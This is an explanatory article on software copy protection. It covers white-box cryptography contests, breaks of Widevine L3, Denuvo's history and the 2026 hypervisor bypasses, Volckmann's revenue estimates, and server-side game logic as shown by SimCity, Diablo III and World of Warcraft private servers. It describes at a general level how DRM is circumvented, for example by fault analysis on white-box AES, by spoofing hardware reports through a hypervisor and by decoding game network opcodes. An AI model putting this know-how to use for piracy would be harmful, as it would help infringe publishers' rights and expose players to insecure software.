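The 2024 contest repeated the task but raised the limits from 20 megabytes and three seconds per signature to 50 megabytes and ten seconds. Under the WhibOx contest's *Competition Rules*, an entry's score was the square of the number of days it survived, multiplied by a factor of at least 1 for speed and small size. Attackers had 24 days after the last date for entries, so any entry still unbroken at the end would have scored at least 576. The highest score on the final scoreboard of the WhibOx contest (2024) was 224.03, so attackers must have broken every entry, and none can have lasted longer than 15 days. The two best design teams broke each other's top entries.

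| Contest | Task | Entries | Unbroken at the deadline | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 0 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 3, all broken by 2020 | more than 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | 0 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA | at least 46 | 0 | less than 15 days |

Protecting a key may be harder in the contests than in commercial products. Contest attackers received source code, while a vendor ships a compiled program and can add defences against debuggers. The contest programs also couldn't rely on a server. But the prizes were small, and someone who wants to pirate films or steal from bank accounts has more reason to persist.

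### Widevine's software tier

The same method also worked against Widevine, Google's DRM system for streamed video, which millions of people used. At Widevine's highest security level, L1, devices decrypt video inside a protected part of the processor. The lowest level, L3, decrypts it in ordinary software and is common in web browsers on computers. In January 2019 the security researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken L3 in a few evenings. He said that its white-box AES was vulnerable to differential fault analysis, which he used to recover the key.

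Buchanan didn't release his tool, so outsiders had little to check at the time. But in 2020 another researcher, Tomer Hadad, published a browser extension that recovered the keys to L3 video. Streaming services commonly limit L3 devices to lower resolutions, which suggests they never expected the software to protect their most valuable copies.

### Using the program as the key

An attacker may be able to use the key without extracting it through *code lifting*, which means copying the whole white-box program to another device and running it there. For example, a pirate who can't find the key in a film player can still copy the player's decryption routine into a program without the licence check and distribute it.

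Chow and colleagues suggested *external encodings* as a defence. The program takes scrambled input or gives scrambled output, and another part of the system does the unscrambling, so the lifted routine is useless alone. But a film player has to unscramble the film before showing it, so the attacker can lift the unscrambling code too. If a server handles the scrambling at both ends, the program no longer computes standard AES, and Alpirez Bock and colleagues consider this of limited practical use.

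Since perfect protection seems out of reach, cryptographers have defined weaker goals. One is *incompressibility*, which means that a program's holder can't produce a much smaller program that does the same job. An attacker has to transfer several gigabytes to copy an incompressible program of that size, which makes malware harder to hide. Chow and colleagues' AES implementation loses this property once someone extracts the key, because the attacker can replace its 770,000 bytes of tables with the 16-byte key and a standard AES program.

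Incompressible ciphers usually have large tables filled with the output of an ordinary cipher. The ordinary cipher's key never ships, so even someone with all the tables would have to break that cipher to find the key. This prevents key extraction, but only for companies that can replace AES at both ends, and the device's owner can still copy the tables.

Chakraborti, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) present an updatable cipher that aims for *longevity*, meaning it should protect a program even if malware keeps leaking pieces of it over a long period. They assume the malware only reads the code and doesn't choose what to read based on what it has learned, so the result doesn't cover an owner with full control. An earlier cipher, Yoroi, was also claimed to provide longevity, but Todo and Takanori Isobe, a co-author of the 2025 work, broke it.

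*One-wayness* means that someone who holds an encryption program can't use it to decrypt. The owner of a one-way AES program could publish it and let anybody encrypt messages that only the owner could read, which normally requires public-key cryptography.

The 2019 WhibOx contest offered extra points for decrypting messages without extracting the key. According to its results, every successful decryption came after somebody had broken the entry completely. This doesn't mean the entries were one-way, since attackers who had the key had no reason to look for another method. In a 2013 challenge at the NoSuchCon conference, participants turned an encryption program into a decryption program without finding the key.

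### Secrecy, renewal and binding

To delay attackers, vendors of white-box programs keep the design secret, replace it often, and tie each copy to one device.

Secrecy clearly helps. Barbu and colleagues, some of whom designed the two best entries of 2021, say those entries would be easy to break for an attacker who knew the design and had reverse-engineered the code. The entries were inspired by a method published for block ciphers in 2022. *Cryptanalysis of ARX-based White-box Implementations* (Biryukov, Lambin and Udovenko, 2023) described practical attacks on that method. But secrecy only delays attackers, and only those who need to understand the program. It didn't protect the 84 entries that Ledger broke without reading them. AI agents that can reverse-engineer programs cheaply will probably shorten the delay for the rest.

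Frequent renewal works well for a live football match, the example from Alpirez Bock and colleagues, because hardly anyone will pay for a pirated stream a week later. It works much less well for films, because an attacker can save a film today and unlock it with a key extracted next month. Devices that are rarely online may also miss the updates.

Renewal also requires a supply of good designs. Only five of the 94 entries in 2017 lasted longer than a week, so a vendor who replaced its program weekly would need a design from the top 5% every time. Changing the key and reshuffling the tables isn't enough, because once Alpirez Bock and colleagues had automated their attack on the Wyseur challenge, they could extract the key from another program of the same design in seconds. Alpirez Bock and Treff therefore recommend that each new version follow a different design strategy, which would be hard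 to do every week. The vendor also has to guess how long each version will last, because nobody has to report a break.

Binding a program to a device is meant to prevent code lifting. The program might need the phone's serial number to decode its tables, for example, so that a copy on another phone produces nonsense. But an attacker who controls the original phone can record the number and supply it to the copy. Binding is much stronger if the program depends on a secret that stays inside a chip, but then the chip provides most of the protection. Alpirez Bock and colleagues conclude that tamper-resistant hardware looks like a much better choice for anything that needs medium- or long-term security.

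These measures suit payment apps better than film players. A thief who extracts a payment key still has to send each transaction to the bank, which can refuse it and issue a new key. Someone with the key to a downloaded film can decrypt it without contacting the seller again.

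## Buying time: Denuvo and time to crack

Vendors of white-box programs sell delay. A week of delay is hard to value for a bank or a streaming service, but somebody has tried to measure its value for computer games. A big game earns much of its money soon after release, so its publisher can profit from a protection that everyone expects to fail within a year.

*Time to crack* is the period from a game's release until a working copy without the protection circulates. Lengthening this period is a different goal from preventing a crack, so a protection that fails after four months may still have done everything the publisher paid for.

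A long average can also be the wrong aim. One product might protect every game for exactly 12 weeks, while another protects half its games for a year but has the other half cracked on release day. The second product's average is 26 weeks, more than twice as long, but a publisher that cares about the first three months should buy the 12-week product.

### Tying a game to one PC

The best-known protection for PC games is Denuvo Anti-Tamper, made by the Austrian company Denuvo GmbH, which is owned by the security company Irdeto. Denuvo's customers include EA, Ubisoft, Capcom and Sony.

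Maurice Heumann, who develops DRM, spent about five months studying Denuvo in the 2023 game Hogwarts Legacy. According to Tom's Hardware, he found that Denuvo takes a *fingerprint* of the PC, a set of details that identify the machine. The game also sends servers a ticket from Steam, the online shop that sold it, as proof of purchase. Heumann couldn't see what the servers did with the ticket, but he assumed they confirm the sale. The PC then receives a token that, as iGuRu.gr explains, is valid only for that fingerprint, so the game won't run if the player copies it to another PC.

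Each activation goes through Denuvo's servers, so Denuvo can see it and can limit how many PCs one customer activates. This gives Denuvo a little of the oversight that the owner of a hosted service has. But a cracker can buy a game, activate it legitimately and then study a fully working copy in private.

A cracker could easily disable a single fingerprint check, so Denuvo spreads its checks through the game's code. It also translates parts of that code into instructions for a private *virtual machine*, a processor simulated by a program inside the game. Ordinary tools for reading PC programs are of little use on the translated code until someone works out what each invented instruction does. The winners of the 2017 WhibOx contest also used a virtual machine to help hide their key.

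Code runs more slowly on a virtual processor than on a real one, so a publisher can translate only part of a game without slowing it too much. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* warns that the translation can undo weeks or months of work to make a game run smoothly.

Heumann needed more than 2,000 *hooks* to get Hogwarts Legacy running on a second PC. Each hook is a small change that intercepts the program at one point. The work is slow because, as Antipov writes in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать*, a cracker who has taken one mechanism apart still faces hundreds of other checks, as well as false branches in the code. A missed check may not cause trouble until someone is hours into the game.

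Heumann left out many details to avoid helping pirates. Maruccia points out in *Developer delves into Denuvo DRM to run Hogwarts Legacy* that a cracker called Empress had already broken the game, so pirates had little need for those details.

### From a month to an hour

Denuvo has gone through several cycles of near-immunity and collapse. The table follows the history in Tom's Hardware.

| Period | How long new games usually lasted |
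|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month |
| The version current in 2016 | About a year and a half with very few cracks |
| 2017 | A day or less |
| 2018 | Weeks or months |
| 2019 | Less again, after crackers fully broke the version then in use |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games remained uncracked, and the rest lasted well past release |
| 2026, counting bypasses | Often hours |

In January 2016, the Chinese group 3DM predicted that pirated games would no longer exist in two years, according to iGuRu.gr's *The Scene, δέκα χρόνια μετά* (2026). Well before the two years were up, crackers were breaking the protection on new games on release day. In Schneier's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017), one reader called protection that lasts a single day "commercially useless".

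Much of the work of cracking one version of Denuvo carries over to every game that uses that version, but a new version puts crackers back near the start. When the Italian group CPY beat version 4.8, TechPowerUp reported that Denuvo had a successor ready and that a game already on sale had quietly received it in a patch. Such a patch helps only if the game hasn't already been cracked.

The quiet years from 2020 to 2025 are harder to interpret. Apparently only two people were cracking current versions of Denuvo, first Empress and then someone called voices38. When so few people do the work, the time to crack depends on how many hours they put in as well as on the strength of the software. If one of them had quit, Denuvo's record would have improved without any change to the product.

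Times to crack are also hard to average. Most games from those years had no crack, so an average over the cracked games leaves out Denuvo's best results. Even for a single game, the figure depends on which crack we count. DSOGaming's figure of more than three years for Hogwarts Legacy is the time until voices38's crack, though Empress had cracked the game long before.

In the summer of 2026 voices38 sped up. After a 21-day pause, the cracker released cracks for five games at once in early September, according to Sobiraj's *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich* (2026). Sobiraj thinks the tools behind them have become highly effective. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) counts six games in about a day, including one cracked by 0xZeOn, a second cracker who had returned to the work. Most of these games were not new. Mortal Kombat 1 came out in 2023, so its publisher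 had already had far more than the first three months of sales. Capcom's Pragmata was more worrying for Irdeto, because voices38 cracked it about a month after release.

### Deceiving the checks from below

By then many pirates no longer had to wait for a crack. In December 2025 a collective called MKDev released a demonstration for the game Persona 5 Royal that left Denuvo's code unchanged and gave it false information about the computer it was running on.

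The method uses a *hypervisor*, a layer of software that sits between the hardware and the operating system. Denuvo is an ordinary program, so it gets its information about the PC from Windows and the processor. A hypervisor beneath Windows can intercept Denuvo's requests and return the answers that a properly activated PC would give, so Denuvo's checks still run and pass.

This kind of bypass takes much less work than a traditional crack. Heumann had to intervene at more than 2,000 places because Denuvo had spread its checks through the game. But the checks all depend on what the machine reports, and someone who controls the machine can change those reports for every check at once. The bypass makers don't need to understand most of the code they are bypassing, so even a perfect obfuscator might not stop them.

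People call several different things a crack:

- A *bypass* of this type leaves the game and its protection as they were. It works only on a PC with the hypervisor installed.
- Voices38's releases patch the checks in the game itself, so they run on an ordinary PC. DSOGaming notes that even these don't remove Denuvo completely.
- A few releases take the protection out altogether. A group called RUNE did this with Assassin's Creed Mirage in September 2026 and presented it as a proof of concept, according to Kicevski (2026), in *Assassin's Creed Mirage Crack Removes Denuvo and VMProtect*.

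Strictly speaking, a game with only a bypass is still uncracked, so its time to crack continues to increase. That is little help to its publisher, because people can already play the game without paying.

The 2026 bypasses came quickly. Tom's Hardware put the time for Resident Evil Requiem at one hour, and a bypassed copy of Crimson Desert was circulating on launch day. In April, DSOGaming reported that Pragmata was playable through a bypass the day before its official release. A group called DenuvOwO also bypassed older games, and PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports that crackers eventually claimed to have bypassed every Denuvo game outside virtual reality.

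The bypass shifts some of the risk and inconvenience of piracy onto the people who play the pirated games. They have to switch off several Windows security features and give a program written by strangers more control over the PC than Windows has. A fault in that program could let other attackers in almost without trace. Well-known distributors of pirated games at first refused to carry the bypasses, but later carried them with a warning label. The inconvenience may not last. In July 2026 DenuvOwO was working on bypasses that would run like ordinary cracks, without a restart, according to PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO работают над запуском гипервизор-взломов как обычных кряков*.

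### New versions and a lawsuit

At the end of March 2026, Irdeto said it was preparing updated versions of Denuvo for the affected games. It promised they would not slow the games down or need hypervisor-level access to customers' PCs. The second promise rules out the most direct response, which would be to run part of Denuvo at the same level as the bypass. Kirigiri, who releases bypasses, argues that Denuvo will never detect them properly from the level at which it now runs.

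That may be too strong, because a fake machine is rarely perfect and Denuvo can check for its flaws. TechSpot reports that Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection took DenuvOwO a few days to crack instead of hours, apparently because its protection was harder. Denuvo used to protect most games for months, so a few days is still a poor result. Publishers could also make a game depend on a server throughout play, as online-only games do, but that would change the product they sell.

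Denuvo GmbH then sued voices38 in California on 14 September 2026 over 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the company relies instead on a US law against breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, which lets anyone harmed sue. Denuvo wants damages and an order that would cover "any past, present, or future video game", as quoted in VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

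Denuvo didn't know whom it was suing. It can't see what a cracker does with a private copy, but a cracker usually has to buy the game first and announce the result afterwards, and both steps leave records on a company's servers. Denuvo listed seven Steam accounts, a Reddit account and a Discord account that it linked to voices38. On 16 October the court let it demand the account details from all three companies.

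The records Denuvo demanded did not reveal the name of the game cracker voices38, according to Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. Discord had only a deleted username. Reddit objected to the demand and handed over nothing. Valve, which runs Steam, produced records for all seven accounts, but they had seven different email addresses and pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India and Kazakhstan. On the day the court approved the demands, somebody changed the player name on one of the accounts to "[deleted]".

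The lawsuit may have had more effect on people it didn't name. DenuvOwO announced its end two weeks after the filing, and *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) links the decision to Denuvo's attempt to identify voices38. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a member mentioned legal action as a concern. The group's closure could not withdraw its method, because MKDev had published documentation of how the bypass works.

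As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly identified voices38. In November Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days and said it was looking at email providers, internet companies, cryptocurrency payments and a private site that distributes the cracks. Voices38, who replied to news of the lawsuit with "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal", has kept releasing cracks, including one for Phantom Blade Zero in November.

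### What a week is worth

The economist William Volckmann, of the University of North Carolina, tried to work out how much revenue Denuvo protects. He studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers seldom release sales figures, so he estimated revenue from public Steam data, such as review and player counts.

Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones could easily mislead if crackers went for the most popular games first, because those games might sell better than others despite the piracy. Volckmann therefore checked whether anything about a game predicted how soon it would be cracked. heise online's *Games* reports that neither price nor user ratings did, and TechSpot adds that popularity and genre didn't either. If the date of a crack is close to random, cracked and uncracked games should otherwise be similar, and we can attribute the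 difference in their later sales to the crack.

WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives his estimates for three dates. The last column applies them to a game that would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it.

| Crack appears | Revenue lost | Loss on a $50 million game |
|---|---|---|
| In the release week | 20% | $10 million |
| After six weeks | 5% | $2.5 million |
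| After twelve weeks | Nearly none | Nearly nothing |

Delaying the crack from the first date to the second, five weeks later, saves $7.5 million, or $1.5 million a week. Each of the next six weeks of delay saves about $400,000. Later cracks do less damage because fewer sales remain. If a crack always cut a game's remaining revenue by a fifth, these figures would fit a game that earns three quarters of its revenue in its first six weeks.

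A publisher has to decide on Denuvo before it knows when the game will be cracked. Suppose it expects a 10% chance of a crack in the release week, a 20% chance of one at about six weeks, and a 70% chance that the game stays uncracked for at least twelve weeks. Its expected loss is 0.1 × $10 million plus 0.2 × $2.5 million, or $1.5 million. Without protection, pirates would have the game immediately and the loss would be about $10 million. Denuvo is therefore worth around $8.5 million to the publisher, before the licence fee.

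Those odds are invented, but the result is close to Volckmann's own. According to TechSpot, he calculated that Denuvo protected about 15% of average revenue across his games, which would be $7.5 million here. (heise online describes the 15% differently, as how much less cracked games earned in their first twelve weeks.)

Volckmann also concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. Several large publishers remove it once a game's early sales are over. This may save them money, since Denuvo reportedly charges some publishers by the month or for each activation.

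### Reviews, players and unhappy customers

A reader's comment under TechPowerUp's *Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Cost Game Publishers 20% in Revenue* objects that the revenue figures are only estimates based on Steam ownership and player numbers. The estimate of total sales may be badly wrong if it assumes the wrong ratio of reviews to buyers, but the percentage difference between cracked and uncracked games is the same whether one buyer in 40 writes a review or one in 80. The objection is stronger if a crack changes that ratio. For example, the people who switch to piracy might be keen players who would have written more reviews than most, and the drop in reviews would then exaggerate the drop in sales.

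The claim that crack dates are random is at least as doubtful. With only eighty-six games, a weak pattern could easily go unnoticed. Volckmann also made an exception for games that no cracking group wanted. If crackers ignore games they expect to sell badly, some uncracked games will be weak sellers, which would make piracy look less harmful than it is.

Every game in the study had Denuvo, so the comparison can show what happens when Denuvo fails, but not how many sales publishers lose by using it. Paying customers put up with activation limits and occasional online checks, and they may lose a game they bought if the activation servers close. Many players also blame Denuvo for stuttering and lower frame rates, though the company denies that it affects performance. RSM's *Studie*, a notice from the Rotterdam School of Management, mentions research at the school suggesting that games with Denuvo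 get worse ratings than games without it. Ratings don't measure sales, but if Denuvo put off 3% of buyers, our $50 million game would lose $1.5 million of what the protection saved.

### The estimates after day-one bypasses

Volckmann's data end three years before the first hypervisor bypass, but PCGamesN applied his figure of up to 20% to the games whose protection was defeated in 2026. The figure is still the best estimate we have for a clean crack on release day. A bypass isn't quite equivalent, because some people who would install a crack won't turn off their PC's defences to use a bypass. For them, the date that matters is still when a proper crack arrives.

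Pragmata had a bypass before release and a crack about a month after. If a $50 million game went the same way, and 40% (a guess) of the people who would use a crack were willing to use the bypass, they would account for 40% of the full 20% loss, or 8% of revenue. The other 60% would wait a month, when the loss from a crack has fallen to roughly 10%, and would account for 60% of that, or another 6%. The total loss would be 14%, or $7 million, so Denuvo would save the publisher $3 million, less than half of what it saved an average game in Volckmann's study. If DenuvOwO or its successors made a bypass as easy to use as a crack, Denuvo would save almost nothing.

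The guess will be hard to replace with a measurement. Volckmann could estimate the effect of a crack because some games were cracked early and others weren't, apparently by chance. When nearly every game is cracked on its first day, no similar group of uncracked games is left for comparison. DenuvOwO's closure might restore one if the time it takes to crack new games starts to vary again.

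## Keeping part of the program on a server

Crackers can defeat Denuvo because everything needed to play the game is already on their PCs. A publisher can avoid this by keeping part of the program on its servers. Crackers then have only black-box access to that part and have to infer what it does from its answers to their queries.

When a publisher says that a game needs a server, it may mean any of three designs:

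| Design | What the player receives | What a pirate must replace |
|---|---|---|
| Licence server | The whole game | One answer, that this customer may play |
| Server-held logic | The game without some of its rules or content | The missing rules and content |
| Streaming | Pictures and sound | The whole game |

Denuvo's activation tickets come from a licence server. Players can easily mistake a licence server for one that runs part of the game, because a game that relies on either stops when the connection fails. Telling them apart requires removing the connection check and seeing how much of the game still works.

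### SimCity without its servers

EA released SimCity, a city-building game from its studio Maxis, in March 2013. The game required a constant connection, and the servers often went down in the first weeks, disconnecting even people who were playing alone, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *SimCity developers say 2013 launch was "heartbreaking"*. Lucy Bradshaw, the head of Maxis, said the game couldn't simply run offline because EA's servers did a significant share of the calculations.

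Journalists at Kotaku disconnected the game, and it ran for about 20 minutes before it detected the lost connection. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Maxis Insider Tells RPS*, an anonymous developer of the game said that the servers did none of the work of simulating a player's city. They passed messages between cities, stored saved games and checked for cheating, and the developer said their replies could take several minutes. That delay is more convincing than the developer's denial, because a city that changes every second can't depend on calculations that take minutes to arrive.

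A modder then switched off the timer that ended the game after a lost connection. Shacknews (2013) reported that the city now ran indefinitely, but that the player couldn't save it or use the features that linked it to neighbouring cities.

Those features did depend on the server. Fox (2014) explains in *Engineering SimCity for Offline Play* that the code for moving workers and goods around a region existed only there. Fox's team needed more than six and a half months to bring it to players' PCs, partly because they had to rewrite it in another programming language. They also had to change how the game saved and loaded.

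EA's claim was therefore roughly right about the region but wrong about the city. A pirate could get a working city by disabling one timer, but would have had to write the regional simulation from scratch. That changed when Maxis released the offline mode. According to PC Gamer's *SimCity offline mode arrives today*, the update let one person run every city in a region and save it locally. This means anyone who installed it also received the regional code.

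### Monsters and loot in Diablo III

Blizzard kept much more of Diablo III on its servers. In this 2012 game, players fight monsters and collect the items they drop. The program on the player's PC draws the world and sends the player's actions to Blizzard, whose servers control the monsters and choose the items. A cheater can change what their own screen shows, but adding a rare sword to the picture doesn't add it to the server's records.

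Jay Wilson, the director of Diablo III, said the game had no offline mode because players of Diablo II had used its offline mode to learn how to duplicate items. With an offline mode for Diablo III, "we would have to put our server architecture onto the client", he said, as quoted in The Escapist's *Diablo 3 “Always Online” Requirement Helps Fight Hackers, Says Blizzard*. Blizzard's chief, Mike Morhaime, later acknowledged that the design also helps against piracy, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Blizzard Acknowledges Diablo III Always-On Acts As DRM*.

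An early replacement server for *Diablo III* showed that players' copies lacked part of the game. *Diablo III R&D* (jhurliman, 2012) is a programmer's account of connecting the test version to this server, which volunteers had written. Players could log in and walk around because the download included the maps and artwork. But the monsters never attacked, and any of them died from a single hit.

Ten years after the game's release, a Russian group called Blizzless published a server that let people play the whole story offline, according to Fossbytes' *Diablo 3 Server Emulation Crack Released After 10 Years*. Blizzless (2022) describes the server as fully functional, though the project's public code page still listed 82 open issues in late 2024.

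Ten years is far longer than Denuvo has protected most games, but we can't credit all of it to the design. From 2013, Blizzard sold console versions with an offline mode, which contained the missing rules but ran on machines that were harder to study. Many people who wanted to play offline could also buy one of those versions, so there was less reason to write a server.

### Rebuilding World of Warcraft

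The most thorough reconstruction of a hidden server is probably the one for World of Warcraft, Blizzard's 2004 online role-playing game, in which thousands of people share a world. The client, which is the program players run, contains the landscape, models and sounds, and the server contains most of the rules. According to an account quoted by PC Invasion, Blizzard's build process gives each side only the information it needs.

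Volunteers have written *private servers*, replacements for Blizzard's servers that work with its own client. teebling's *My thoughts on Nostalrius’ Post Mortem* quotes one group's history, which dates the first organised work to 2003, before the game was on sale.

The volunteers first have to learn the message format. Every message starts with a header that gives its length and an *opcode*, a number for the type of message, such as "this player has started to move forward". A decoder hosted by Osmocom documents the format for an early version of the game. In messages from the server, the length and the opcode take two bytes each, with the larger part first in the length and the smaller part first in the opcode. If the four bytes are 0, 10, 238 and 1, the length is 10 and the opcode is 238 + 1 × 256 = 494. Blizzard encrypts nearly all of these headers, but the client has to decrypt them,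 so someone who studies the client can find out how.

Next, they connect a real client to Blizzard's servers and record the traffic, which shows what the server sends after each action and when. wotlkdev's *Core Network* says that all the opcodes and message structures in one widely used server come from such recordings.

The owner can interfere with this step by changing the messages. According to VegasEQ's *Packet and Opcode Analysis*, EverQuest's owner changes the opcodes with every patch, so new recordings are mostly unreadable until somebody works out the new numbers. But a private server needs to work with only one version of the client, so once volunteers have decoded that version, later changes don't affect their copy.

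The messages don't contain the rules that produced them, so volunteers have to infer the rules from what they observe. According to wotlkdev's *Emulation*, they wrote down numbers while playing and studied old YouTube videos. They programmed the behaviour of spells and bosses largely by hand. Blizzard went years without running the version of the game that many of them were copying, so they also took data from earlier private servers, along with any mistakes in it.

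### Where the copies are wrong

One such mistake concerned armour, which reduces the damage from weapons. A player's post on Blizzard's forum, *Elite NPC Damage is Way Off (Plausible Evidence)*, says that bosses had 4,691 armour on the larger private servers. The player cited evidence from 2006, in which a spell that displays an animal's statistics showed 3,731 armour for two bosses.

In the original game, a target with armour A blocks a fraction A / (A + 5,500) of a top-level player's physical damage. The boss would block 40.4% of the damage with 3,731 armour and 46.0% with 4,691. Even if the volunteers had the formula exactly right, using 4,691 instead of 3,731 would make players on the private server do about 9% less damage, so a group that relied on weapons would need about 10% longer to kill the boss.

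Few players would notice a 9% difference, and some came to remember the copy as the original. When Blizzard tested its own re-release of the game in 2019, players complained that enemies were too weak. Mein-MMO's *WoW Classic is indeed significantly easier than many players thought* reports that Blizzard compared damage in the re-release and the original and found it almost identical, and suggests that private servers had given people the wrong impression.

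Even so, the copies were good enough for many people. A private server called Nostalrius opened in February 2015 with the 2004 version of the game. After a little over a year, it had 800,000 accounts and 150,000 active players, according to Nostalrius' *Nearly One Million Gaming Accounts Lost in Legacy Servers*. *Azeroth as Theatre* reports that an average of 13,000 people were logged in at once.

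### Which rules give themselves away

We can think of each answer from a server as one sample of a hidden function that takes what the player does and returns what happens next. How many samples someone needs to reconstruct the function depends on what kind of function it is.

An attacker can easily copy a fixed table by looking up each entry, so copying the prices of 5,000 items takes 5,000 requests. If the game shows items at random instead, the attacker will need about 45,000 observations to see every item at least once, because most of the later ones are repeats.

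Simple formulas take even fewer samples. If damage equals *a* times the player's strength, plus *b* times the weapon's power, plus *c*, then three well-chosen fights give three equations, enough to find *a*, *b* and *c*. Random variation increases the number of samples needed. If a monster drops a sword about 1% of the time, measuring the rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes roughly 9,500 kills. One player might give up before that, but a thousand players who share their results need fewer than ten kills each.

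Limiting queries does little to protect a game's server-side code, because an attacker can collect samples through ordinary play. A password site can treat a hundred wrong guesses as suspicious, but a game company can't ban players for killing monsters, since legitimate players do the same.

Rules that depend on the past are much harder to recover. If a boss's next move depends on the players' last six actions, and each action is one of ten, an attacker has a million histories to test. Rare cases are also easy to miss. An attacker who samples 100,000 situations at random has a 90% chance of never seeing a rule that applies in one situation in a million.

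Some of what a server provides can't be worked out from a pattern. Nobody can calculate the text of one quest from the text of the others, so volunteers have to see each quest or write their own. Auction house prices depend on what thousands of people are selling at that moment, so yesterday's recording doesn't give today's prices. A copy of Blizzard's software also would not have supplied the 50 volunteer game masters who, according to Motherboard, helped players and removed gold sellers on Nostalrius.

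A company that protects a program by keeping part of it on a server should therefore choose parts that are large, that change or that depend on history. A short formula is a poor choice, even if it is the cleverest part of the program. Large hosted AI models are a less clear case, because people can partly copy their behaviour by training another model on their answers.

### Splitting other programs

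Software-protection researchers have tried to do the same for programs that weren't designed around a server. In 2003, Xiangyu Zhang and Rajiv Gupta proposed an automatic method that picks important variables in a program, finds the calculations that affect them, and moves those calculations to a secure machine. The rest of the program runs on the customer's computer and requests results when it needs them. Zhang and Gupta judged the security of a split by the kind of function an attacker would have to recover from those results, and ranked constants and linear formulas among the weakest.

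The main technical drawback is delay. Suppose a request and its answer take 30 milliseconds. A program that makes one request a minute loses 0.05% of its time, too little to notice. If it makes 1,000 requests for each second of ordinary work, and waits for each answer before sending the next request, that second becomes 31 seconds. So the calculations a program repeats most often usually have to stay on the customer's computer. Sending requests in batches helps only if the program can prepare several before it needs the first answer.

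A 2020 experiment by Viticchié and colleagues gives some direct evidence that splitting a program hinders attackers. They asked master's students to attack a small program, and 89% succeeded when it had no protection, compared with 52% against the most effective split. Moving several small pieces of code to the server worked better than moving fewer large ones. The drop in success fits the result of Ceccato's prize challenge, where the only programs to survive depended on a server. But over half the students still succeeded against the best split, even though they weren't professionals and didn't have months to work on it.

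### Sending only pictures

When a game is streamed, no part of it is on the player's device to study. The game runs in a data centre, which sends compressed video and sound to the device, and the device sends back button presses. A pirate who records the video gets only a recording of somebody playing, and would have to remake the game to have a copy of it.

Streaming rarely protects a game from piracy, because publishers usually sell ordinary copies of the same game and pirates can crack one of those. It also doesn't stop every kind of cheating, since a program can find opponents in the streamed video and aim at them.

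Streaming is also the most expensive design to run. An online role-playing game can serve thousands of people from shared machines, but a streaming company has to supply the graphics hardware for every connected player. At 20 megabits a second, an hour of video is 9 gigabytes. Delay also matters more than in Diablo III, which can draw the player's own movements immediately while it waits for the server. At 60 frames a second, a new frame appears every 17 milliseconds, so a 40-millisecond round trip puts the player more than two frames behind, before counting the time to compress and decompress the video.

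Google closed its streaming service, Stadia, in January 2023, a little over three years after launch. Customers couldn't keep the games they had bought, though Google refunded them.

### Suing people who rebuild servers

A successful reconstruction turns hidden rules into a program that anyone can copy, so companies have gone to court to stop people from distributing or running such programs. An important early case concerned bnetd, a free replacement for Battle.net, Blizzard's online service for StarCraft and its other games. Battle.net refused players without a valid key from a purchased copy, while bnetd let them in. In 2005 a US appeals court ruled against bnetd's developers, who had accepted licence terms that forbade reverse engineering. The court found that bnetd also broke the same law on digital locks that Denuvo is now using against voices38, and that the law's exception for making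 programs work together did not protect the developers.

Nostalrius closed in April 2016 after a legal demand, so Blizzard didn't need a court ruling. Blizzard argued that leaving Nostalrius alone would damage the company's rights (Kerr, 2016, *Blizzard finally breaks silence over Nostalrius' closure*). Three years later Blizzard opened official servers for the old game.

The latest large case is Turtle WoW, a private server that had added its own quests and places to the old game since 2018. It peaked at about 72,000 players, according to PC Gamer (2025). Blizzard sued in August 2025, and in April 2026 a California court entered judgment for Blizzard on seven claims, according to PCGamesN. The two sides also reached a confidential settlement, so the case is weaker evidence than bnetd of how judges would decide a contested dispute. Turtle WoW's team announced that the servers would close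 on 14 May, according to PC Gamer's *Turtle WoW classic server announces shutdown after Blizzard wins injunction*.

The court also barred the team from giving its code to anyone who might start a successor. PC Gamer's *Blizzard wins injunction against vanilla World of Warcraft private server* notes that such servers "rarely just lay down and die". Such an order can work only if the code hasn't already spread. Blizzless put its Diablo III server on a public site, where people had copied it 353 times by late 2024.

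In June 2026 Blizzard sued another private server, according to The News International's *Blizzard sues popular WoW private server Project Ascension* (2026). Some publishers do permit private servers, and PC Gamer mentions approved ones for EverQuest and City of Heroes.

### When the owner turns the server off

A game that keeps some of its logic on a server works only while somebody pays for the servers and staff, whereas a game shipped whole can keep working after its publisher stops supporting it. Amazon will close its online game New World on 31 January 2027, less than six years after more than 910,000 people played it at once, according to Inven Global's *Amazon’s MMORPG New World to Shut Down in 2027*.

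The closure of The Crew, a 2014 racing game from the French publisher Ubisoft, caused the most anger. Much of the game could be played alone, but it always needed Ubisoft's servers. Ubisoft shut them down on 31 March 2024 and then removed the game from customers' accounts. In September 2025, after about a year and a half of work, volunteers released The Crew Unlimited, a replacement server that lets people play again on a PC, online or offline. Their work was easier because the cars and the map were in the original game files, but players therefore need a copy of those files.

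The Crew's closure led Ross Scott, who makes videos about games, to start a campaign called Stop Killing Games. It asks publishers to leave a game playable when they end support, for example by adding an offline mode or releasing the server software, but not to run servers for ever. Publishers would release the part of the program they had kept on their servers, but only after the game had stopped earning money, when protecting that part is least valuable.

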